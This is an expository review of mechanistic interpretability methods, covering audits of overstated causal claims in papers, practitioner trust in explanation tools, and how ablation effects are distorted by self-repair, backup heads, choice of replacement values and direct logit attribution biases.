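In 2026 two groups audited interpretability papers. One compared the wording of causal claims with the methods behind them, and the other looked for the assumptions those claims depend on. Both groups argued that the field should change how it reports results, so neither audit is neutral. But both groups describe their procedures in enough detail for a reader to see where the numbers are weak.

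### Wording that goes beyond the method

Joshi and colleagues applied Pearl's three levels to 186 claims from 50 conference papers, workshop papers and preprints dated 2021 to 2026. They chose the papers to cover the field's main methods, not at random. They gave each claim two scores. The method score is the highest level of claim the experiment can support, and the wording score is the level the sentence seems to express.

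| Level | Methods | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Probing, inspecting attention, seeing which texts activate a sparse autoencoder feature | "correlates with", "predicts", "is decodable from" |
| 2. Intervention | Ablation, activation patching, steering (adding a vector to the activations to shift the output) | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| 3. Counterfactual | Tests that a component is necessary or that a mechanism is the only one | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "stores", "the circuit" |

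A claim has a gap if its wording scores higher than its method, and a few kinds of gap recur. Researchers train a probe to read a property from a layer and write that the model "encodes" the property, which is a gap of two levels. They patch some components, see the output change and write that they have found "the circuit", which suggests it is the only one. Or they ablate a component, see the behavior get worse and call the component "necessary", although the ablation doesn't rule out other ways of producing the behavior.

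Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5% had a gap (95% confidence interval 44% to 63%). The gap was one level in 76 claims and two levels in 23. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average gap rate, 64% across 16 papers, compared with 35% across seven papers on practical applications. The rate was about the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space doesn't seem to explain the strong wording.

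Of the 186 claims, 150 rested on an intervention and 36 on association alone, so researchers in this sample usually changed the model to test their claims. In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that mechanistic interpretability research rarely refers to causality. Both observations could be true if researchers run causal experiments but describe them with words like "encodes" that leave the causal claim vague.

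The same breakdown shows that no claim rested on a level 3 method, so every claim with level 3 wording counted as a gap. The 53.5% therefore largely measures how often researchers use words like "encodes" and "computes". One of the audit's examples of level 3 wording is a sentence about a circuit that "moves names from subject to output". It's hard to write a paper about a circuit without such sentences, because the purpose of the paper is to explain what the parts do. This may be why circuit papers had the highest rate.

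The scoring is also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and scored the claims under human oversight. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then rescored all the claims from a fixed prompt. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 41.9% this time, almost 12 points below the original result. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the models' agreement was 0.66 for methods but 0.56 for wording, below the 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance as substantial agreement. The confidence interval of 44% to 63% accounts for the choice of papers but not the choice of scorer, so the true uncertainty is wider.

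This is difficult partly because people disagree about what the verbs mean, and even the audit is inconsistent. Its scoring guide puts "encodes" on the highest level, but the checklist Joshi and colleagues offer authors puts "X encodes Y" on the lowest. A probing result reported as "the model encodes tense" would have the largest possible gap under the guide and no gap under the checklist.

Joshi and colleagues themselves raise another objection, that "the circuit" may by convention just mean "the circuit we found", without implying that it is the only one. When they removed the 12 gaps that rested only on such conventional wording, the rate fell to 47%. They scored "may encode" the same as "encodes" because they wanted to measure what a reader could take away from a sentence, not what its author believed.

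According to the audit, the gap rate is not evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. One of its worked examples is a paper that described an algorithm as fully reverse-engineered. That claim went beyond the paper's method, but several groups have independently replicated its findings. The audit does show that readers can't infer the strength of the evidence from the verb a paper uses, which matters most for people who read only the abstract.

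### Scores that stand in for an argument

The second audit is *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026). An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for a result to support a causal claim. Suppose a researcher patches a head and the model's answer changes. To conclude that the model normally uses this head to produce the answer, the researcher must assume that the patch did not activate a parallel route that is usually idle, and that the score, such as the logit difference, measures the behavior being studied.

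Causal claims depend on assumptions that vary by method. A researcher who says that a sparse autoencoder feature causes a behavior assumes that the feature is a real unit of the model's processing, rather than one of many equally good ways to divide up the activations. A researcher who ablates a neuron and sees no effect can conclude that the model doesn't use a concept only if the ablation removed all the model's information about that concept.

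Lin and Liu argue that papers often treat a validation score, such as faithfulness, as conclusive evidence for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would justify doing so. The "Mary" study shows why this is a problem, since the smaller circuit had the better faithfulness score even though it left out the backup heads.

Lin and Liu first audited ten hand-picked papers. One person coded the papers and searched their main texts. No paper had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five clearly used a validation score in place of a causal argument, and three partly did. The other two, both studies of how such scores can mislead, kept the score separate from the argument.

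Two people then coded 30 papers. Again, none had a dedicated section, and between 19 and 26 used a score in place of an argument, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements between the coders. Under the stricter rule, these included all six papers on sparse autoencoders, all three on causal abstraction (which matches a network's activations to the variables of a simpler causal model), and only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that researchers who use patching are more careful because others have already published examples of misleading patching results. That is plausible, but the groups are very small.

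The larger audit is weaker evidence than it seems because the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract and basic details such as venue and year. Abstracts don't contain sections, so finding no dedicated section in 30 papers is almost no evidence that the papers lack one. The evidence from main texts comes from the first ten papers, six of which discussed assumptions in some form. Abstracts also have room for a score but rarely for the reasoning behind it, which probably inflates the count of 19 to 26. Agreement between the two coders, corrected for chance, was 0.43 on whether a score replaced an argument and 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions.

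Some of Lin and Liu's coding of studies is also questionable. They describe the "Mary" study as patching 10 attention heads and code it as having no test that could count against its assumptions. The circuit in that study has 26 heads. The study also included a completeness test designed to detect missing parallel routes, and the researchers reported that the circuit failed the hardest version.

Lin and Liu are still right that a validation score doesn't identify a mechanism by itself, and their full-text coding of ten papers suggests that papers seldom explain what else is needed. Peer review doesn't reliably correct this omission. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) cite two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same behavior. A third paper later found that both were partly correct. They argue that the field has no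 agreed standard for a good experiment, so each reviewer decides what counts as enough evidence. Like the two audits, their paper proposes guidelines to fix this.

### What practitioners check

What researchers publish may differ from what convinces them in their daily work. Surveys and experiments are better evidence of what convinces them, but most of these study people who use feature attribution, a family of methods that score how much each input contributed to a prediction. For example, a chart might show that a person's age raised the predicted chance that they have a high income. Such a claim is about inputs, not components such as attention heads, so applying these studies to interpretability researchers is again an inference.

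Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. About 71% had used feature attribution. Participants could choose several answers to many of the questions:

| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How they checked the explanation | Compared it with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
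| | Ran sanity checks | 38.2% |
| | Used quantitative metrics | 35.3% |
| | Did not check faithfulness, or assumed it | 23.5% |
| Why they chose the method | Easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| | Popular | 47.1% |
| | Backed by rigorous research | 29.4% |

Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge is the most common check, but it is risky. A model can reach the right answer for the wrong reason, and an explanation that matches what an expert expects may hide this. This check is also the most exposed to the preference for plausible mechanisms that psychologists have found in the laboratory. In the same survey, 44.1% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was one of their main difficulties. The sample is small, and Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to take part.

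Published work looks somewhat better on this point. Moshkovitz and colleagues also used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three major machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By that classification, 56% of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness, though the classification did not cover how well they did so. Only 11% included a study with users.

Practitioners also have to choose between explanations when attribution methods give conflicting accounts of the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the people interviewed had encountered such conflicts in their daily work. In the paper's online study, 86% of responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or came from people who did not know how to resolve the conflict.

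### Trust in charts that are wrong

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether data scientists notice faults in a model's training data. They planted several faults in US census data, then trained models on it to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the predictions spike at 38. They then watched 11 data scientists explore the data and a model using one of two popular interpretability tools.

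The session covered six common problems, and participants noticed an average of 2.5. Only four of the 11 noticed the problem with age. Participants were still fairly confident that the explanations were reasonable, at 5.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. One participant saw the spike at 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Two others trusted a tool partly because it was public or popular.

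A survey of 197 data scientists then tested how much the content of the explanations mattered. About half saw normal charts, and the rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw the false charts were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were about as confident as the others in the explanations, and they rated the model about as ready for use. One participant used a false chart to build a story about a married, college-educated, full-time worker whose high income "makes actual sense".

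People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less confident in both the explanations and the models. However, the correlations between experience and confidence were weak (−0.17 for the explanations and −0.27 for the models), and some experienced participants also accepted the false charts.

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues later tested whether interpretability tools improve people's answers at all (*Interpretability Gone Bad*, 2024). They gave 119 machine learning practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a similar dataset and model. One group had no built-in tool and had to write or find code for any explanation they wanted. The other four groups each had a different tool. Two tools produced fixed charts, and two let people explore the model interactively.

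| Group | People | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No built-in tool | 25 | 19.7 minutes | 59% |
| Fixed charts, first tool | 24 | 3.9 minutes | 44% |
| Fixed charts, second tool | 25 | 4.6 minutes | 42% |
| Interactive, first tool | 22 | 3.3 minutes | 41% |
| Interactive, second tool | 23 | 4.6 minutes | 42% |

The researchers made some answer options plausible by matching them to the most obvious part of a chart or to common beliefs about income. Some of these options were correct, but many were not. People with a tool chose a plausible option 60% of the time, and people without one did so 39% of the time. Kaur and colleagues conclude that the tools encourage people to stop at the first answer that seems good enough. The researchers had hoped that interactive features would make people think harder, but these features did not improve accuracy.

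The groups differed in more than whether they had explanations. People without a tool could open hints that led to some of the same outputs, and they were far more likely to write their own code and read the documentation. Their advantage may have come from this extra work. In this experiment, unlike the earlier one, experienced people seemed no less likely to settle for a plausible answer.

These results give some reason for concern about interpretability research, where software can now produce a patching chart in minutes. But the participants were paid with a gift card to answer questions about a model they didn't know. Researchers who spend months on one circuit have more time to find mistakes, although they may also want their account to be true more than the participants did.

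### Studies of people judging model components

A few studies have asked people to judge parts of a neural network. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) recruited raters from a Slack channel for machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. They described what individual features and neurons seemed to respond to, and rated each one's interpretability from 0 to 100. The raters found sparse autoencoder features more interpretable than neurons, and features from the study's circuits more interpretable than random ones.

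The raters also often labeled a feature by its topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns. So even people with relevant training may settle on a meaningful description and miss a duller one that fits better. But they were judging whether they could understand a feature, not whether it caused anything.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) comes closer to testing causal judgment. It is about the pictures that researchers use to show what a unit in an image-recognition network responds to. In more than 12,000 trials, 323 online workers and two of the study's authors looked at nine reference pictures for a unit, then at two copies of a new image, each with a different region covered. They chose the copy that they thought would still activate the unit strongly. The task tests causal understanding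 well because participants had to predict the result of an intervention. However, it doesn't show which evidence would persuade them that a unit caused a behavior, and almost none of them were researchers.

A few searches of the preprint server arXiv turned up no experiment that varies the cues interpretability researchers see and measures what they conclude, though one may have been published elsewhere. In a simple design, researchers would read descriptions of attention heads and say how confident they are that each head caused a behavior. The descriptions would vary in whether ablating the head has a large or small effect, whether the head is in an early or late layer, and whether they include a neat account of its job. If the heads came from a small network built with a known mechanism, the experimenters could also check whether the participants were right.

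## Ablation experiments: what the size of an effect shows

When a researcher removes a component and the behavior disappears, only the removal can explain the difference, because the prompt and the rest of the model are the same in both runs. It is therefore natural to conclude that the component was producing the behavior. Neuroscientists reason in a similar way about damage to part of the brain. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments that give reasons to doubt that a component's importance should be defined by how much its ablation hurts performance, though the paper says this definition seems reasonable.

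Researchers can safely infer that removing a component caused the drop in performance, but the size of the drop is a less reliable measure of how much the component normally contributes. The drop may be too small because other components compensate for the loss, or too large because the removal disrupts processing unrelated to the component's function.

### Two heads that can each do the job

Suppose heads A and B both write the right answer into the residual stream, and a later component passes the answer on if at least one of them has written it.

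| Heads left in place | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| A and B | 3 |
| B only | 3 |
| A only | 3 |
| Neither | 0 |

A researcher who ablates one head at a time finds no effect either time and concludes that neither head matters. But either head is enough to produce the behavior, and removing both abolishes it. This is a case of overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with a standard example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and the bottle shatters. It would have shattered without Suzy's rock, and it would have shattered without Billy's. By Lewis's definition, neither throw caused it to break. (People in laboratory studies tended to credit the earlier of two sufficient events, but here neither is earlier.)

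Ablation can understate a neuron's contribution even when activations vary by degree rather than switching on or off. Suppose two neurons both excite a third, whose activation levels off near 10. Either neuron alone raises it to 9, and together they raise it to 10. Ablating one lowers the third neuron's activation by only 1, while ablating both lowers it by 10. Researchers usually keep only the components whose effect exceeds some cutoff, so a cutoff of 2 would exclude both neurons.

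Mueller argues that ablating components one at a time biases the field's findings. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, this method will tend to miss those kinds. Engineers can often remove many of a model's weights with little loss in performance, which is good evidence that networks are redundant in general. But Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination, in which several components are each sufficient to cause the same behavior, in a large language model. Several causes of one effect usually add up, so ablating any one of them has a measurable effect.

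*Circuit Condensation* (2026) used extra training to concentrate a behavior into a smaller circuit, then cut the circuit's connections. On the John and Mary task, cutting all of them lowered accuracy to 0.52, compared with 0.98 after cutting the same number of random connections. Yet only 15% of the circuit's connections mattered when cut individually, and 0% did in circuits from models without the extra training. All of these figures are medians over eight models. Other connections may compensate when one is cut, or each connection may contribute too little to notice.

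Mueller distinguishes overdetermination from preemption, in which one cause prevents another from acting. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, Billy's hits nothing, though it would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown. Mueller counts the backup name movers as a case of preemption. Backup heads are easier to find, because a researcher can ablate the known heads and look for others that take over. With overdetermination, the researcher doesn't know which heads to remove together, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

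One remedy is to patch in both directions, since denoising can find causes that noising misses. In the example above, restoring either A or B alone raises the logit difference from 0 to 3. Mueller also suggests searching over sets of components step by step, and developing methods on toy models with built-in redundancy.

A component can also strongly affect an intermediate step while having little effect on the output, so an ablation that leaves the output unchanged doesn't show that the component has no effect. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. To look for hidden steps of this kind, Mueller returned to a published circuit in the small model Pythia 70M that continues numbered lists. The circuit contained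 a feature for "the next item in a sequence" with nothing leading into it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that feature instead of on the model's answer, and found features for single numbers, which fed features for lists of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences.

### Damage that later layers offset

McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they replaced the output with that layer's output on other prompts, and compared the direct and total effects on the logit of the model's top answer.

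McGrath et al. (2023) expected the total effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less after the ablation.

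Later layers compensated most when a middle layer was ablated, restoring about 70% of the lost logit. A researcher who took the remaining drop as the ablated layer's contribution would underestimate it by a factor of about three. The compensation was also fairly regular. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating the layer's direct effect to the later compensation explained 92% of the variance. The model's developers didn't use dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout therefore can't be the whole explanation for compensation, although Wang and colleagues had suggested that it produces backup heads.

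Whole layers are large, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary text instead. In their main experiment they ran the model Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data and replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They defined self-repair as:

self-repair = change in the right answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

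Suppose a head's direct effect on a logit is 0.5. Ablating the head changes that effect by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model made up for 60% of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many late heads across several model families, but it was incomplete and noisy. For the same head, there could be almost no self-repair on one token, while on another the repair could exceed the head's original contribution, so that removing the head improved the prediction. So no fixed correction can recover a head's contribution from the drop measured after removing it.

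They think repair is less of a problem for research on circuits, which only has to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an important one may still stand out when repair hides much of its effect. But researchers could misclassify borderline components, and on narrow sets of prompts, repair may hide the entire effect.

### Where the repair comes from

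Some of it involves no other component at all. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S that reflects the stream's overall size. This step is called normalization. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. S falls to S′, and everything that remains counts for more. For a head with nothing after it except normalization, Rushing and Nanda derive:

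change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. A 2% rescaling is enough to nearly reproduce the example above, in which 0.3 was repaired. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they warn this figure is only a rough guide.

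Another part comes from components that normally lower the answer's logit. Suppose one component adds x to that logit, and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the first also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda found small sets of neurons that behave this way, and the neurons differ from prompt to prompt.

The remaining possibility is that other components take over the function of the removed ones. Gong, Lu and colleagues tested this on the "Mary" circuit in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The researchers then removed the name movers again but held the backup heads at their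 original outputs, so they could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backup heads' response does support the behavior. Normalization explains little of this response, since the heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance when the researchers held normalization fixed.

Gong and colleagues also proposed a way to find backup heads. They ablate each remaining head twice, once with the name movers in place and once without, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. This ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact model alone. The intact model's poorer result is expected, because measuring a head's individual effect there cannot distinguish a completely idle backup from a head that does nothing. The method did less well on other circuits. Its rankings agreed with directly measured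 repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average agreement was only 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

A researcher can't tell from the drop alone which of these explanations applies to the head with a direct effect of 0.5 and a measured drop of 0.2. If another component always subtracts 0.3 in response to the head, then 0.2 correctly measures the head's net contribution. If a backup adds 0.3 only when the head is missing, then 0.2 understates what the head does on a normal run.

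### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the components that seem to repair the damage from an ablation were already opposing the signal before it was removed. An ordinary ablation compares the model with the signal present and with it removed. In this comparison, a component that switches on when the signal disappears can look the same as one that always responds in proportion to the signal. Researchers have to vary the signal by degrees to tell the two apart.

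Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact they asserted. In each model, the researchers found one or two neurons that accounted for a little over half of the model's preference for the correct answer. They set these neurons to various activations and measured how later parts of the model responded.

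Let a(x) be a neuron's activation on the original prompt x, and a(x′) its activation on the partner prompt x′. Let m be the midpoint between them, and Δ = a(x′) − a(x). Replacing the neuron's activation with a value v then gives a dose of:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its activations on the two prompts, and −1 sets it to the partner's activation. Setting the neuron to any value corresponds to some dose, but the dose depends on the prompts. If the original activation is 4 and the partner's is 0, then m = 2 and Δ = −4, so replacing the activation with zero gives a dose of 2(2 − 0)/(−4) = −1. If the partner's is 2 instead, then m = 3 and Δ = −2, and the same replacement gives 2(3 − 0)/(−2) = −3.

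| Replacement value | Dose when activations are 4 and 0 | Dose when activations are 4 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation (4) | +1 | +1 |
| Partner's activation (0 or 2) | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −1 | −3 |
| Average of all four activations (2.5) | +0.25 | −0.5 |

Zero ablation replaces the signal with its opposite in the first pair of prompts, but in the second it pushes the neuron's activation well beyond what either prompt produces. Averaging the two results therefore mixes the effects of two different interventions.

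Ahmad and colleagues proposed that a later component's contribution to the verdict equals a constant plus γλ, where λ is the dose. They call a component with a negative γ a counterweight. Suppose the constant is 0.1 and γ is −0.4. The component then contributes −0.3 on a normal run (a dose of 1), +0.1 at a dose of 0 and +0.5 at a dose of −1. Someone who saw only the −0.3 and the +0.5 might conclude that the component had changed to compensate for the ablation, although the same formula gives all three figures.

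The researchers tested 81 later directions, mostly single neurons. For each direction, they fitted a line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +0.5 and −0.5, where its typical error was about 9% of the direction's range. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 directions, and 52 of those were counterweights. In the "Mary" circuit, they varied the signal in name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Seven of the ten heads in later layers followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including five of the backup heads. The strongest counterweight by far was head 10.7, a negative name mover.

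There are important limits to this evidence:

- The main experiments cover one task, and the researchers chose directions linked to words for truth or falsity. The large share of counterweights may not hold elsewhere.
- The law holds only for doses between +1 and −1. Beyond −1 the responses level off.
- The test doses lay between the fitted ones, so the results show a smooth response without showing that a straight line is better than a gentle curve.
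- The count of seven heads depends on a choice in the analysis. With another choice of reference values, all ten passed.
- Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out components that are idle in the intact model and switch on only after an ablation.

Their account can fit Gong and colleagues' findings, because a backup head can favor "Mary" overall and still respond negatively to the name movers' signal. Gong and colleagues found that the backups' contribution grew step by step as they removed more name movers, as would happen with a standing response. So "counterweight" seems to describe most of the backups in the "Mary" circuit better than "dormant spare" does.

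*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) partly checks this by measuring what contributes to the repair in a larger model, GPT-2 XL. After ten heads that retrieve the right name were ablated, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Known suppressing heads accounted for 0.32 logits of this, because they lowered the answer's score less after the ablation. All other heads and MLPs accounted for 0.51 logits, and normalization for the rest. The known suppressing heads therefore explain only about a third of the repair, but the 0.51 logits may include the effects of suppressing components that nobody has identified.

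Gupta and colleagues also found that repair depends on model size. When they removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution from Pythia models, the smallest (410 million parameters) restored about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost, while the largest (12 billion) restored only about 0.12. The same loss would therefore look harmless in the small model but serious in the large one. These results come from template sentences with names, and from one trained model of each size.

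### When the ablation itself does the damage

A dose of −3 is a reason to be cautious about large effects too. Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation can create internal states that no input would produce. The model wasn't trained on such states, so a drop in performance may reflect general disruption. Replacing an activation with its average doesn't always prevent this. Mueller mentions an example of Neel Nanda's in which two neurons' activations always lie on a circle, but their average is its center, which no input produces. In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues found that average replacement took head 9.9 outside the range of +1 to −1 for 8% of prompt pairs, and head 9.6 for 40%. Comparing the two heads' effects would therefore mean comparing a mostly normal disturbance with a much rougher one.

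*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists two options besides zero, an average and the activation from another prompt (resample ablation). One is to add random noise to the model's input, and the other is to search for the constant that does the least harm. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested whether these methods give similar results. They first compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then retested the "Mary" circuit, changing one choice at a time.

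Wang and colleagues got their score of 87% by replacing whole components outside the circuit with average activations, at particular token positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections between components instead, the score rose to a median well over 100%. They point out that ablating connections matches the original hypothesis best, because Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections. Using activations from other prompts lowered the score, and so did ablating at every token position. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one.

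A score above 100% means that the circuit's output favors the right name more strongly than the whole model's output does. Faithfulness is supposed to measure how similar the circuit is to the model, so a score of 130% is as bad as a score of 70%.

A circuit's score also depends on whether the researcher averages before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging first gives the circuit a score of 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%)/2 = 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that computing the percentages first substantially raised the real circuit's score. They also found that scores varied widely between prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points and a few reaching tens of thousands of percent. A good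 average can therefore hide poor matches on individual prompts, including those where the model makes mistakes.

Some researchers don't think there is one correct ablation method. One example is a tiny transformer built to report what proportion of the preceding characters are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another input (resample ablation) changes nothing, but replacing it with zero (zero ablation) removes information the model needs. The connection therefore counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. Which result is right depends partly on whether keeping track of positions is considered part of the task.

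More recent work has found the same sensitivity in other models. *Circuit Condensation* tested its circuits with activations from altered prompts. When it switched to average activations, the accuracy of two circuits for completing code documentation fell to 0.00, while a third still scored 0.92. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits did slightly better on the kind of input they had come from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation and in none under mean ablation. Under zero ablation it was near zero and reversed in two models. A researcher using only resample ablation might have concluded that the circuits were specialized.

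*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation while acknowledging that it can push a model outside its normal states and remove variation the model depends on. It defends this choice on the practical grounds that a stricter test was much harder to pass and that mean ablation gave more complete circuits than activation patching.

Sometimes the choice of ablation method makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum, so that 3 + 3 became 7. Whether certain heads were ablated with zeros, with averages or with activations matched to each problem, the model gave the ordinary sum every time instead of the off-by-one answer. Here the kind of change is as persuasive as its size. If ablation had disrupted the model more broadly, it would probably have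 made many kinds of mistakes, but it skipped only the step of adding one.

### What a reported effect supports

An effect size is hard to interpret without the replacement value, the effect of removing comparable components at random, and some test for redundancy. With that information, different results support different claims:

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Large drop under one ablation method | The behavior is sensitive to this particular replacement |
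| Large drop under several methods, and little from comparable random removals | The component takes part in the behavior on these prompts |
| Small drop when ablated alone | The model can manage without the component under this ablation |
| Small drop alone, large drop when ablated with others | The components back each other up, or one limits another's effect |
| Small drop alone and after removing known backups | The component probably matters little here, unless the search missed a backup |

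None of these results shows what job a component does or that it is the only mechanism. They also apply only to the measure and prompts tested, because a component may affect an intermediate step or matter for other inputs. For the name movers, the results support the claim that removing all three lowers GPT-2 small's preference for the right name by about a tenth, and that removing them together with eight backup heads does nearly twice the damage expected from the separate ablations.

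## Position in the network and timing in training

In the laboratory experiments, people often treated the order of events as evidence of what caused what. Researchers who study a language model can use at least three orders as cues: the order of the layers, the order of the tokens in the text, and the order in which components and abilities appear during training. Each can rule out some candidate causes but can't show that a remaining candidate is the actual cause.

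Within one pass through the model, each layer reads only what earlier layers have written, so a later layer can't affect an earlier one. Heads in the same layer can't affect each other either, because they work in parallel. Whether a head can affect the MLP in its own layer depends on the model. Oskin (2026) notes in *Through the Looking Glass* that the MLP in a standard design reads what attention has just written, but in the Pythia models attention and the MLP read the same input. Late layers can still influence early ones in later passes, because each word the model produces becomes input for the next pass.

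Token order imposes a similar constraint. In the models discussed here, a head can use information only from the current token and earlier ones. Any component that detects the repeated "John" in the John and Mary sentence must therefore act at the second "John" or later.

Training order rules out fewer explanations than position in the network does. An attention head that forms after a behavior has appeared can't have produced it originally, although it may have taken over producing it since. A head that forms at the same time as the behavior may be its cause, or both may result from some other change in the model.

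### How direct logit attribution favors late layers

Researchers often rank components by direct logit attribution, which estimates how much each one adds directly to the answer's logit. The model computes that logit as the dot product of the residual stream at the last token and a fixed vector for the answer. Direct logit attribution does the same with one component's output, skipping the layers in between. If the answer's vector is (1, 2) and a head's output is (0.5, 0.25), the head's direct effect is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Rushing and Nanda show that if the final normalization is treated as fixed, these direct effects add up to nearly the whole logit. The method needs only one run and doesn't alter the model.

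The weakness of direct logit attribution is that it ignores what a component contributes through other components. Suppose head A, in an early layer, writes a code for "Mary" in a direction that has no direct effect on the logit for "Mary". Head B, in a late layer, reads the code and adds 3 to that logit, but would add nothing without the code.

| Head | Direct effect | Drop in the logit when ablated |
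|---|---|---|
| A (early) | 0 | 3 |
| B (late) | 3 | 3 |

Direct logit attribution assigns all the credit to head B, even though B got its information about the name from head A. Ablating each head shows that both matter, but the resulting drops aren't shares of the credit, because they add up to 6 when the heads together contributed only 3.

In a model with GPT-2 small's design, Oskin found that attribution gave the later half of the layers about twice as much credit as the earlier half. But removing the 16 top-ranked components in the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half. One reason for the gap between credit and effect is that vectors written by early layers change on the way to the output. A vector written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the end, while one written in the last third of the model kept up to eight tenths.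 The gap did not always appear in models that other people had trained, so there is no standard correction for depth.

The bias also affects which components researchers can describe. Oskin named components by the words they most often helped to predict. Only 1% or 2% of neurons in the first layers appeared among the top contributors often enough to get a description, compared with 95% in the last layer. A researcher looking for components with understandable functions would therefore find mostly late ones, even if early components mattered just as much.

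Direct logit attribution can also give an early component too much credit. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied a head in the first layer of a four-layer model. Six heads in the third layer read its output and wrote roughly the opposite, removing about 91% of it. When the researchers stopped those six heads from reading the first-layer head's output, most of it stayed in the residual stream.

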